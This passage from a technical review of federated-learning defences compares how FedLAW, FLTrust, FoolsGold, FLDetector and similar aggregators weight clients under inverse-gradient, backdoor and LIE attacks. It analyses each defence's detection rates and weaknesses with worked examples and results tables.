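FedLAW may miss some reversing clients on MNIST because they report normal losses. The MNIST results fit this explanation, since recall is higher for label flipping, which does disturb the losses, than for the inverse-gradient attack in all eight settings. But reversing clients also have clean data on CIFAR-10, and FedLAW catches nearly all of them there. At $q = 0.9$ it catches a larger share of them than of label flippers. Normal losses may make detection harder, but they can't fully explain the misses on MNIST.

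Disagreement among honest clients is another possible cause, because it makes a reversed gradient harder to spot. If it were the main cause, recall should fall as the data become more skewed. On MNIST, increasing $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers recall with 20 or 40 attackers but raises it slightly with 60 or 80. Given the spread between runs, the table shows no clear effect of skew.

The number of clients changes the balance between FedLAW's two signals, gradient alignment and loss. Dividing the same images among 200 clients instead of ten gives each client about 15 local training steps per round instead of roughly 250. If gradients stay similar from step to step, each client's total gradient is about 17 times smaller. The alignment term multiplies two of these gradients, so it shrinks almost 300-fold, while the starting weight shrinks only 20-fold. Relative to that weight, alignment acts about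 14 times more slowly than with ten clients, and a given gap in loss acts 20 times faster. This would favour detecting backdoor clients over clients that reverse their gradients.

It could also help explain the CIFAR-10 results, where smaller batches give each client about three times as many steps per round as on MNIST. Parsa and colleagues suggest instead that CIFAR-10's more complex images may help detection. We can't separate these explanations using the table, because the networks also differ between the two datasets and no setting varies the number of clients.

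Finally, the server may stop adjusting the weights too early. Parsa and colleagues tracked the attackers' average weight in a separate test on MNIST, with 80 attackers and $q = 0.9$. Each attacker sent its reversed gradient plus a little noise and reported a false loss, either equal to the honest average or up to one standard deviation below it. The average weight fell below 0.0001 around round 22 when the attackers reported the honest average, and around round 28 when they reported losses 0.3 or 1 standard deviations below it. In the main experiments, the server stops updating weights after round 20, so some reversing clients may have been a few rounds short of the threshold.

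If so, the missed attackers had little influence, which the accuracy results support. With 80 attackers at $q = 0.9$, FedLAW reaches 87.41% on MNIST under the inverse-gradient attack, close to its 87.88% under the backdoor, where no attacker keeps any weight. If the eight or so missed attackers had each held as much weight as an honest client, the average across all 80 attackers would have been about a tenth of an honest client's weight. That is above the 1/14 at which the model starts to unlearn the attackers' digits, so accuracy should have fallen sharply.

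The cap makes such small weights possible because it lets 110 of the 120 clients hold the entire total, so the other ten can have almost nothing. The average number of missed reversing clients on MNIST ranges from one to eleven, so most or all of them could be among those ten. The detection count includes a client as missed whether its weight is 0.0002 or 0.009.

### When the server guesses wrong

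A real server would rarely know the true number of attackers. If 40 of 200 clients are malicious but the server prepares for 80, it must exclude at least a quarter of the 160 honest clients, and precision can't exceed 0.5 even if the ranking is perfect.

Preparing for too few attackers is more dangerous than preparing for too many. Suppose there are 80 attackers and the server prepares for 40, with $s = 160$ and $t = 1/150$. At least 150 clients must hold weight, but only 120 are honest, so at least 30 attackers keep some. Together the attackers hold at least a fifth of the total weight, so the average attacker has more than a third of the average honest client's weight. That is far above 1/14, so even a perfect ranking would not stop an inverse-gradient attack on highly skewed data.

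With no attackers, a server that prepares for 20 wrongly excludes 20 to 30 honest clients. The experiments start at 10% malicious clients, so they don't measure how much these exclusions harm the model when there are no attackers.

A server that starts at $s = n$ and gradually lowers $s$ still has to decide where to stop. Parsa and colleagues suggest cross-validation. That should work against reversed gradients, because the model improves markedly once the attackers are excluded. But accuracy is a poor guide against a backdoor, and the server could settle on a value of $s$ that still includes attackers.

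### Which honest clients lose their place

The harm from wrongly excluding an honest client depends on what data that client holds. At $q = 0.9$, each of the 20 clients in a digit's group has 4.5% of that digit's images. The model loses little if FedLAW excludes ten honest clients from ten different groups, but it loses 45% of one digit's images if all ten come from the same group. Parsa and colleagues do not report which honest clients FedLAW excludes.

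The experimental design also leaves out the hardest case for an honest client, which is having data unlike anyone else's. Attackers fill whole groups, so every honest client shares its main digit with 19 other honest clients. A hospital that is the only one treating a rare disease would have no similar clients. If its unusual data give it a low score, a quota may exclude it round after round, and the model would lose its only chance to learn about the disease.

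False rejections can fall repeatedly on the same few honest clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports how often its backdoor detector, FedMAST, rejects honest updates. Under one attack, five honest clients sent 8.27% of the honest updates but accounted for 28.26% of the false rejections. FedMAST rejected 82.98% of their updates, compared with 19.00% of those from other honest clients. These figures imply that it rejected about 24% of honest updates overall, an average that hides the much higher rate for the five clients.

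The honest clients that FedMAST rejected did not have especially unusual labels. The most common label made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% across all clients, and the spread of labels was similar too. Even with every client's label mix, it would have been hard to predict which honest clients FedMAST would reject.

### Detectors that set their own number

Some detectors decide in each round how many clients to exclude. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) looks only at changes to the network's last layer, where clients that train towards the same false label leave similar patterns. One filter scores how closely each client follows the average update. After the early rounds, a second filter also sorts clients into two clusters and rejects one. It uses an estimate of the number of attackers to decide which cluster is honest, but the estimate does not set the clusters' sizes.

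They measured each part on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds, using an edge-case backdoor. By default, a quarter of all clients are malicious, and ten clients take part in each round.

| Part of FedGrad | Attackers caught | Honest clients flagged | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 0.95 | 0.36 | 48.17 | 81.62 |
| Second filter | 0.68 | 0.35 | 76.04 | 81.74 |
| Both filters | 1.00 | 0.43 | 2.99 | 81.75 |
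| Both, with trust score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.54 | 82.13 |

When 95% of the attackers were caught, the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time. Catching all of them brought its success rate below 3%, but the complete system also flags 30% of honest clients. FedLAW excludes at most about 8% of honest clients in any setting of the two attacks in the earlier table, though it is given the number of attackers.

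Much of FedGrad's false-positive rate comes from its threshold. The first filter flags every client whose score is above 0.5 or above the median, whichever is lower, so it flags about half the clients or more, even if all are honest. With ten clients, of whom 2.5 are attackers on average, a filter that flags five and catches 95% of the attackers also flags about 35% of the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues measured 36%.

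The trust score protects some of these clients. A client scores 0.25 in a round when the filters flag it and 1 otherwise, and the server overrides the filters if the client's average score is above 0.75. This helps a client that the filters flag in fewer than a third of its rounds, but not one whose data make it look suspicious most of the time.

A server with its own trusted data can test each client's model directly. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that measures each model's loss on such data, splits the losses into a low and a high group, and averages only the models in the low group. With five of ten clients flipping signs from round 15 onwards, this method kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 65.48%. Multi-Krum reached 65.46%, but only because the server supplied the number of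 attackers in advance.

This method also excludes at least one client in every round, unless all losses are equal, because the model with the highest loss always falls in the high group. Kritharakis and colleagues report no false-positive rate, but in their runs without attackers, the method reached 67.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.31% for plain averaging. The drop is small because all ten clients hold random draws from the same data, so the clients are interchangeable. They leave skewed data to future work. With such data, an honest client with 90% sevens would probably do badly on a test set with equal numbers of every digit, and the server could exclude it along with the attackers.

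## Client weights and trust scores in other aggregators

FedLAW scores clients on gradient alignment and loss. Other aggregators use an update's direction, its distance from the rest, its similarity to other updates, or the client's past behaviour. Most of their formulas are simple enough that you can work out by hand how they affect a reversed update and a backdoor update.

### Direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset of its own, 100 examples by default. In each round the server trains on this *root dataset* just as a client would, which produces a reference update $g_0$. Each client's *trust score* is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

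$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right).$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages the updates in proportion to their scores. For three clients and a reference of (1, 0), this gives:

| Update | Cosine | Trust score | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Reversed, (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
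| Backdoor, (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.414 |

The reversing client gets zero weight from the first round on, while the backdoor client keeps 41% of the weight. The combined update is (0.88, 0.29), so the model still moves towards the backdoor. Scaling up the malicious update doesn't help the attacker, because the server gives (100, 100) the same score as (1, 1) and shrinks both to length 1.

FLTrust scores each round separately, so a backdoor client's score does not have to decline over the rounds as it did in FedLAW's traces, and it may even rise. Suppose the client's update is (1, $p$), where $p$ comes from the poisoned examples and shrinks as the model learns them. The score is 0.71 at $p = 1$, 0.89 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.995 at $p = 0.1$.

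Cao and colleagues tested attacks that optimise the malicious updates to push the model as far as possible against the honest direction, with 20% of clients malicious. On six datasets, FLTrust's error rate under these attacks was at most 4 percentage points higher than FedAvg's without an attack. They did not run the plain inverse-gradient attack, but they did test a backdoor whose updates the attackers multiplied by the number of clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under FedAvg, 96% under the median and trimmed mean, and 2% under FLTrust.

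The rescaling is probably a large part of why that figure is as low as 2%. It undoes the amplification, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that averaging cancels most of an unamplified backdoor. Lian and colleagues found that FLTrust admitted nearly two thirds of the malicious updates, which is closer to what one would expect from the trust score alone.

Setting negative scores to zero keeps the combined update from becoming too long or reversing direction. If the server used the raw cosines, the reversed update in the table would get a weight of −1, turning it into a helpful (1, 0). But the sum of the scores, by which the server divides, would drop from 1.71 to 0.71, making the combined update about four times too long. If the negative scores outweighed the positive ones, the combined update would reverse direction. Cao and colleagues tested the raw-cosine variant on MNIST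 with moderately skewed data, and its error rate was at least 90% under every attack.

With no attack, the same variant had an error rate of 28%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The two rules are identical when every cosine is positive, so some honest updates must have had negative cosines with the reference, and FLTrust must have given those clients zero weight.

In the example of the two pneumonia hospitals, if 60% of the scans in the root dataset show pneumonia, the reference update raises the baseline parameter by 0.1. Hospital B's honest update of −0.4 then has a cosine of −1 on that parameter, the same as a reversed update. The server can't avoid this problem by training only on its own data, because a model trained on just the 100 root images had an error rate of 21%.

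Direction can also serve to correct an update instead of weighting it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe a method called DRAG that pulls each update $g$ towards a reference $r$:

$$\lambda = c\left(1 - \frac{\langle g, r\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|r\|}\right), \qquad v = (1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}\,r.$$

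The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. For an exact reversal, $g = -r$, the formula gives $v = (4c-1)\,r$. This result still points opposite to the reference when $c$ is below 0.25, is zero at $c = 0.25$, equals the reference at $c = 0.5$, and is three times the reference at $c = 1$. A backdoor update of (1, 1) changes much less. With a reference of (1, 0) and $c = 0.5$, it becomes (1.06, 0.85), keeping 85% of its backdoor component.

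In DRAG the clients apply this correction themselves, so a malicious client could skip it. Xiao and colleagues therefore add BR-DRAG, a version for systems under attack that takes its reference from a vetted dataset on the server. The attacks they describe include sign-flipping but no backdoor. DRAG gives every participating client an equal share of the average, so a chart of its weights would show equal weights under either attack, even when the correction has completely changed a client's contribution.

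### Distance

At the geometric median $z$, where the total distance to the updates $x_i$ is smallest, the unit vectors from $z$ to the updates add up to zero. Rearranging this condition gives RFA's weights:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\|x_i - z\|}{\sum_j 1/\|x_j - z\|}.$$

No client's weight ever reaches zero, however far away its update lies.

The earlier example of ten clients, four of them malicious, shows how RFA and FLTrust differ. All the honest updates have a first coordinate of 1 and differ in the second. The attackers send either (−1, 0) or (1, 1), and FLTrust's reference is (1, 0).

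| Aggregator | Attackers' share, reversed | Combined update | Attackers' share, backdoor | Combined update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% | (0.20, 0) | 40% | (1, 0.40) |
| FLTrust | 0% | (0.86, 0) | 36% | (0.81, 0.25) |
| RFA | 25% | (0.51, 0) | 59% | (1, 0.80) |

(Under the backdoor attack, every point from (1, 0.6) to (1, 1) has the same total distance. The table uses the midpoint.)

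RFA cuts the reversing clients' share of the weight from 40% to 25%. That is enough here but would not be on highly skewed data, where Parsa and colleagues saw RFA's accuracy fall to 10%. But RFA raises the backdoor clients' share to well over half, because their four identical updates lie close to some of the honest ones and pull the median towards themselves, which gives them more weight as it gets closer.

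### Resemblance between clients

An attacker who controls many fake clients, known as *sybils*, usually trains them all towards the same goal. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, use this in a defence called FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of clients that resemble one another. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
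2. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between the totals of every pair of clients.
3. If client $j$'s highest similarity to anyone exceeds client $i$'s, the server scales $s_{ij}$ down by the ratio of the two. This "pardoning" protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. Each client gets a score $a_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}$. The server divides all the scores by the largest one.
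5. The client's weight is $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off below 0 and above 1.

The constant $\kappa$ is 1 in most of the experiments. At that setting, a client with a rescaled score below 0.38 gets no weight, and one above 0.62 gets full weight. Suppose that, after pardoning, two sybils have a similarity of 0.9 and no honest client has a similarity above 0.2. Each sybil's score is 0.1, or at most 0.125 after rescaling, so neither gets any weight.

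In the ten-client example, FoolsGold removes all four attackers under either attack because they send identical updates. But under the backdoor attack, only three of the six honest clients keep full weight. One gets zero weight because its update equals the attackers', and two whose updates resemble each other keep less than 5%.

Reversing clients don't have to send copies. If each reverses its own honest update, the similarity between any two of them is

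$$\cos(-g_i, -g_j) = \cos(g_i, g_j),$$

exactly what it would have been if both were honest. FoolsGold can then favour the attackers. Suppose two reversing clients hold different data and have a similarity of 0.2, while each honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to some other honest client. The attackers get full weight and the honest clients get half.

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to counter label-flipping and backdoor attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held MNIST images of a single digit. With no defence, two sybils that labelled every 1 as a 7 made the model misread 96.2% of ones as sevens. Under FoolsGold, similar attacks by five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time on both digits and faces, whether or not the clients' data overlapped. The defence also held when 990 sybils joined ten honest clients. It fails against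 a lone attacker because it relies on similarity between attackers' updates, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum.

Most of these experiments skipped step 1 and compared only the current round's updates. Fung and colleagues tested the effect of using past updates separately, with five sybils that trained on one image at a time. The sybils' updates were so noisy that the attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared updates from single rounds, but it failed when FoolsGold compared the accumulated totals.

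Ozdayi and colleagues found FoolsGold much less effective. Against it, a plus-sign backdoor succeeded 100% of the time on clothing images spread evenly across clients, and 98.5% of the time on digits from 3,383 writers. They report that FoolsGold gave all clients the same or nearly the same weight throughout training. FoolsGold's weakness against lone attackers can't explain the failure on the writers' digits, because about three attackers took part in an average round. A likelier reason is that these attackers stamped only half the images of one class and trained normally on everything else, so their updates may have resembled honest updates almost as much as they resembled one another.

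*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats similarity between clients as a sign of honesty. It finds the group of clients whose updates are most alike, takes the group's centre as a trusted starting point, and keeps only the updates similar to that centre. In the ten-client example, the most similar group consists of the four backdoor attackers and the one honest client that sends the same update. FoolsGold gives these five clients zero weight, while FAROS could build its trusted group around them. This can happen even when most clients are honest, because the attackers' updates can be more alike than those of a diverse honest majority.

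Before comparing updates, FAROS exaggerates the differences between their large and small values. It normalises each update and raises every value to a power while keeping its sign:

$$g^* = \operatorname{sgn}(g)\,|g|^{\varphi}, \qquad \varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD_t}.$$

Here $D_t$ measures how much the clients' directions vary in round $t$. The power is high when the updates are very similar, which Hu and colleagues take as a possible sign of a stealthy attack. It falls towards 1 when the updates differ more, so that honest clients with unusual data don't stand out even more.

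The effect of raising normalised values to the power $\varphi$ depends on which coordinates carry the backdoor. With $\varphi = 2$, the cosine similarity between an honest update (0.5, 0.2) and a backdoor update (0.5, 1) falls from 0.75 to 0.39, which makes the attacker easier to spot. But for an honest update (1, 0.1) and a backdoor update (1, 0.5), it rises from 0.93 to 0.97, because the power shrinks the coordinate that carries the backdoor. Hu and colleagues report lower backdoor success and higher main-task accuracy than earlier defences. They did not design their method to stop reversed gradients, although a reversed update keeps a cosine similarity of −1 with its honest original at any power.

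### Behaviour over time

FLAIR, a defence from 2023, tracks how often the directions in a client's update flip and keeps a reputation for each client. In its simplest form, a flip score is the share of parameters on which the client's update has the opposite sign to the previous combined update. An honest client with a flip score of 0.3 would have a score of 0.7 if it reversed its update. The gap is wide while training makes steady progress, but near the end, when updates are mostly noise, both honest and reversed scores approach 0.5.

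A backdoor barely affects the flip score. If it changes the sign of 2% of the parameters, the score moves by at most 0.02, which is probably far less than the differences between honest clients.

A reputation draws on evidence from several rounds, so a single error does less harm, but the response is slower. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every client starts with a reputation of 1. If the shared model's evaluation gets clearly worse after a round, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in that round by a penalty below 1. After a good round, it multiplies the participating clients' reputations by a recovery rate slightly above 1, up to the maximum of 1. With a penalty of 0.5 and a recovery rate of 1.1, an honest client that shares one bad round with an attacker needs eight good rounds to recover. The reputation determines how likely the server is to select a client,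 not how much weight the client's update gets.

This rule responds to reversed gradients because they make the model worse. A backdoor leaves the evaluation almost unchanged, so the attacker would keep a reputation of 1. *FLARE* (2025) uses more evidence, including the consistency of a client's performance, statistical anomalies and its behaviour over time. It reduces the weight of suspicious clients according to their reputation instead of excluding them.

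FLDetector compares each client with its own past. As *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes it, the server predicts a client's model from earlier ones and flags the client if prediction and reality differ greatly over several rounds. The usual mathematical tool for such a prediction is a first-order expansion. If $H$ is an estimate of the loss's curvature, the client's next gradient should be about

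$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

If a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss is $w^2/2$, the curvature is 1. When $w$ moves from 2.0 to 1.8, an honest client's gradient also goes from 2.0 to 1.8, as predicted.

| Client | Predicted gradient | Actual gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest in both rounds | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reversed in both rounds | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
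| Honest, then reversed | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |

A client that reverses its gradient in every round is fairly predictable. The prediction error comes only from the curvature, which has the wrong sign, and it shrinks as the model's steps get smaller. The error is nine times larger in the round when a client switches from honest to reversed gradients. A steady backdoor client is even harder to distinguish from an honest one because, like an honest client with unusual data, it sends the true gradient of a slightly different loss.

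*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to differences between the clients' data. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that attackers who behave consistently keep large FLTrust scores over many rounds, and that FLDetector classifies all of them as honest.

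History is more useful against backdoors when another test has already found signs of one. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a defence for networks without a central server, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each participant searches every model it receives for a small pattern that forces one particular answer. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar pattern. Honest models can also produce such patterns when one class dominates the sender's data, but different neighbours then find different patterns, whereas a real trigger looks much the same to all of them.

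ARGUS rejects an update when enough neighbours agree to reject it. After a set number of consecutive rejections, the sender becomes *suspected*. Enough further rejections within a limited period lead to permanent *ejection*; otherwise, the sender becomes *trusted* again. Biswas and colleagues report that this cut backdoor success from over 70% to below 7% in all their settings, with accuracy within 5 percentage points of a defence that knew who the attackers were. Because ARGUS keeps track of past rejections, it catches persistent attackers that individual checks occasionally miss. A reversed update contains no trigger, so ARGUS would have no basis for rejecting it.

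### Loss and combinations of signals

In Kritharakis and colleagues' method, the server averages only the models with a low loss on its trusted data, so each client gets either no weight or an equal share. The server separates low-loss from high-loss models by 2-means clustering, which starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, and assigns each model to the nearer centre.

This approach is well suited to countering the inverse-gradient attack, because a client that reverses its update has in effect moved its model in a direction that increases the loss. Kritharakis and colleagues' method requires only one honest client besides the server, so it can work even when most clients are malicious.

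The experiments do not include a backdoor, but the clustering rule may have a weakness when backdoor and inverse-gradient attacks happen at once. Suppose six honest models have losses between 0.48 and 0.52, two backdoored models have losses of 0.55, and two reversed models have losses of 0.90. The high-loss group then contains only the reversed models, and the server accepts the backdoored ones. Without the reversed models, the rule would split the rest near 0.52 and reject the backdoored ones, possibly along with one or two honest models.

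Combining several signals should make it harder for an attacker to escape all of them. Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *OptiGradTrust*, compute six numbers for every update:

- **Reconstruction error:** how badly a neural network trained to reproduce updates reproduces this one.
- **Reference similarity:** the cosine with a trusted update from the server.
- **Peer similarity:** the average similarity to the other clients' updates.
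- **Length** of the update.
- **Sign consistency:** how well the pattern of positive and negative values matches what the server expects.
- **Shapley value:** an estimate of how much the client's update improves the shared model on validation data.

A neural network and a reinforcement-learning component turn these numbers into a weight, so there is no short formula for it. A reversed update has a normal length, but it should score poorly on reference similarity, sign consistency and Shapley value. A backdoor update could look normal on all three. The Shapley value in particular would not help detect it, because clean validation data contain no trigger.

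Karami and colleagues tested OptiGradTrust against sign-flipping, label flipping, noise and two kinds of amplified updates, with up to 30% malicious clients, but they did not test it against a backdoor. They report over 97% accuracy on MNIST and 94% on brain scans of Alzheimer's patients with highly skewed data. On the scans, OptiGradTrust was up to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than FLGuard, an earlier defence that also combines several signals. OptiGradTrust also changes how clients train, so its accuracy does not measure the quality of its client weights alone.

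### Votes without client weights

Ozdayi and colleagues' robust learning rate scores parameters instead of clients. For each parameter $j$, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates and sets its step size to

$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The same step size applies to every client's value for a given parameter. Each client keeps its FedAvg share in every round, whether or not it is malicious, so there is no client weight to track.

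The robust learning rate's vote reduced the plus-sign backdoor's success rate on the clothing images to zero, compared with 100% under FedAvg, FoolsGold and the median, while accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. The accuracy loss grows with the number of attackers, because the threshold $\theta$ has to exceed that number. With 40% malicious clients and a higher threshold, Ozdayi and colleagues still measured zero backdoor success, but accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 92.7% under FedAvg.

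Like the threshold in Wang and colleagues' invariant aggregator, the robust learning rate's threshold $\theta$ can't handle both backdoor and inverse-gradient attacks once about a third of the clients are malicious. If six honest clients agree and four malicious ones reverse their gradients, the signs add up to 2, below the 5 needed to outvote four attackers. The invariant aggregator would then leave the parameter unchanged, but the robust learning rate reverses the step and moves the model in a direction that increases the loss.

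Ozdayi and colleagues tested whether attackers who negate their loss could get a backdoor past the vote. The attack failed. On the clothing images, the backdoor succeeded 0.7% of the time and accuracy was 90.8%. But only 10% of the clients were malicious, too few to bring a unanimous honest vote below the threshold. The server also had to limit the length of updates, because the attackers' updates became so large that training would otherwise have diverged.

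### The signals compared

The table combines the calculations above with the experimental results. "Strong" means the signal can remove most of the attackers' influence under the given conditions.

| Signal | Example | Inverse-gradient attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | FLTrust | Strong from the first round, but honest clients with unusual data can also score zero | Weak, because an update can carry a backdoor and still point broadly the right way |
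| Distance | RFA | Partial, because weights fall but never reach zero | Weak, and can increase the attackers' weight if their updates are close together |
| Loss | Loss-based clustering | Strong if the server measures the loss on trusted data, weak if clients report it on their own clean data | Weak on clean data, stronger if clients truthfully report high losses on random labels |
| Mutual similarity | FoolsGold | Weak unless the attackers send near-copies | Strong against sybils with very similar updates, useless against a lone attacker |
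| History | FLDetector, ARGUS | Strong when a client changes its behaviour, weaker when it reverses every update | Weak alone, useful once another test can recognise the backdoor |

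## Experiments in which attackers change over time

An aggregator that learns its weights over many rounds gives attackers more ways to interfere. They can report false losses while the server is still learning the weights, start attacking after the weights have settled, or leave before the server adjusts them.

### False losses

In Parsa and colleagues' test of false losses, mentioned earlier, the reversing clients gained little by lying. When they reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average, rather than equal to it, their weights were slightly higher in the early rounds. Their mean weight fell below 0.0001 at about round 28 instead of about round 22.

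A mean of 0.0001 across 80 attackers adds up to 0.008, less than the 0.009 that a single client can hold under the cap in the main experiments.

Lying probably gained the attackers so little because honest clients have similar losses. In a separate run on MNIST with 40% backdoor clients, honest clients' losses differed from their mean by only about 0.04 on average. If the spread was similar here, reporting a loss one standard deviation lower means reporting about 0.05 less. At $\beta = 0.01$, that adds 0.0005 to the score in each round, a tenth of the starting weight. Parsa and colleagues suggest that the server could reject much lower losses as outliers. Such a filter might also reject an honest client with unusually easy data, such as a hospital with only routine scans.

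Their argument for why the lie must fail is weaker than the measurement. They say that a false loss may raise an attacker's weight for a while, but that the attacker then contributes more to the combined update, which makes its conflict with honest clients more visible. In the simplest case the opposite happens. If attackers with a share $a$ of the weight send $-g$ and everyone else sends $g$, the combined update is $(1-2a)g$, and an honest client's alignment exceeds an attacker's by

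$$2(1-2a)\,\|g\|^2.$$

Raising $a$ from 0.40 to 0.45 halves this gap, and at 0.50 it disappears. The cap doesn't prevent that, because 80 attackers with a weight of 1/110 each would hold 73% of the total. FedLAW suppressed the attackers in the experiment, but with 40% malicious clients it had little room for error.

### Weights that stop changing after 20 rounds

In the main experiments, the server freezes the weights after round 20, which avoids a second exchange with the clients in 180 rounds on MNIST and 380 on CIFAR-10. Parsa and colleagues justify the freeze by assuming that attacks start early. They also observe that the weights change most in the first 10% to 20% of rounds and hardly at all afterwards.

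By the paper's own estimate, 20 rounds is short, at 10% of the 200 rounds on MNIST and 5% of the 400 on CIFAR-10. In the test with false losses, the attackers' weights were still falling after round 20, so the server can't have frozen them then, and the test shows how FedLAW performs when it keeps updating. If the server had frozen the weights at round 20, the attackers would have kept a combined weight of roughly one client's full weight or more. On highly skewed data, the threshold for serious harm is 1/14 of an honest client's weight, or about 0.0006. The paper reports when the attackers' mean weight fell below 0.0001, but this doesn't show whether it was already below 0.0006 by round 20.

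A client that turns malicious after the freeze keeps its weight. FedLAW is by then a weighted average with fixed weights, the kind of rule that Blanchard and colleagues proved a single malicious client can control. Limiting the length of updates prevents complete control but doesn't restrict their direction. Suppose 80 of the 200 clients turn malicious after the freeze. They were honest while the server was choosing its 120 clients, so about 48 of them should be among the 120. Those 48 would hold 40% of the weight, as much as all 80 would hold under FedAvg.

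The damage from a late reversal might build up slowly at first, because a well-trained model's gradients stay small until it starts to get the attackers' examples wrong.

Parsa and colleagues say the server can counter late attacks by continuing to update the weights or by refreshing them periodically, with modest additional communication. They give no accuracy figures for either option under a late attack. Refreshing the weights every tenth round would add only 18 exchanges on MNIST after the freeze. However, in the test with false losses, it took about 22 weight updates for the attackers to lose their influence. At one update every ten rounds, that would take about 220 rounds, longer than the whole training run. An effective refresh would therefore need a series of updates in consecutive rounds.

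A refresh also starts from a worse position than the first round does. Parsa and colleagues' theoretical analysis of an attack that begins after an honest period assumes that all clients have equal weights when the attack begins. After a freeze, the 48 late attackers that hold weight have up to 0.009 each, while 80 other clients have none. At least 110 clients must hold weight, and only 72 of the current holders are honest, so to exclude every attacker the server would have to restore at least 38 honest clients whose weight is zero. Each needs a score advantage of up to 0.009 over the attacker it replaces, which corresponds to 0.9 units of loss at $\beta = 0.01$ but 91 units at $\beta = 0.0001$. Resetting every weight to 1/200 before a refresh would remove this disadvantage.

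### Two groups with different starting rounds

The double attack combines reversed gradients with noisy copies of the shared model. It changes only early in training, when one group of attackers starts in round 2 and the other in round 5.

Clients that send back a copy of the shared model contribute an update of zero, so they add noise and slow training but don't push it backwards. The double attack is therefore milder than a full inverse-gradient attack. With 40% attackers at $q = 0.9$, FedAvg reaches 68.28% accuracy on MNIST and 39.48% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.00% on both when all the attackers reverse their gradients. Under the double attack, FedLAW reaches 87.47% and 59.98%, and Bulyan is close behind with 85.47% and 59.02%.

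The double attack is harder to detect, however. Averaged over the eight settings for each dataset, FedLAW catches 78% of the attackers on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% and 99% under the inverse-gradient attack.

With 80 attackers on MNIST at $q = 0.9$, FedLAW misses about 15. At most ten clients can have almost no weight without being excluded, so the missed attackers should together hold at least five clients' worth of weight. Yet accuracy is within half a point of the result under the backdoor attack, where FedLAW misses no attackers. The missed attackers may therefore be mostly clients that send noise. These clients have clean data, so their losses look normal, and their updates neither agree nor conflict much with those of honest clients.

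The staggered start could also explain the misses, because the server has fewer weight updates left before the freeze. Parsa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the attack's mixed and changing nature, which covers both explanations. Starting both groups in the same round would help separate the two explanations.

### Updates close to the honest average

Parsa and colleagues argue that attacks that stay close to the honest average, such as *A Little Is Enough* (LIE), are too weak to matter because the attackers' updates follow the honest direction and the cap limits each client's weight. They also point out that FedAvg, which has no defence, does relatively well.

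The table gives test accuracy (%) at $q = 0.9$. The last column shows FedLAW under the inverse-gradient attack for comparison.

| Attackers | MNIST, LIE, FedAvg | MNIST, LIE, FedLAW | CIFAR-10, LIE, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, LIE, FedLAW | CIFAR-10, inverse gradient, FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.06 | 90.15 | 66.54 | 66.49 | 66.26 |
| 20% | 88.54 | 89.51 | 64.30 | 61.79 | 64.41 |
| 30% | 86.92 | 86.30 | 51.71 | 46.22 | 62.95 |
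| 40% | 84.22 | 70.10 | 33.04 | 28.34 | 59.38 |

The claim holds with 10% attackers, since LIE does no more harm than the inverse-gradient attack, but it fails with 40%. FedLAW's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then less than half as high under LIE as under the inverse-gradient attack, and on CIFAR-100 it falls to about 1%, the level of random guessing. The argument about the cap depends on attackers being a small minority, but 80 attackers at the cap could together hold most of the weight.

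FedAvg does relatively well only because many defences do worse. On CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers, the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all end at or very near 10% accuracy, while centred clipping reaches 34.11%, slightly more than FedAvg. Including the runs at $q = 0.6$, FedAvg beats FedLAW in all eight CIFAR-10 settings and in five of the eight on MNIST. Some of these differences are tiny, but the gap on MNIST with 40% attackers is 14 points.

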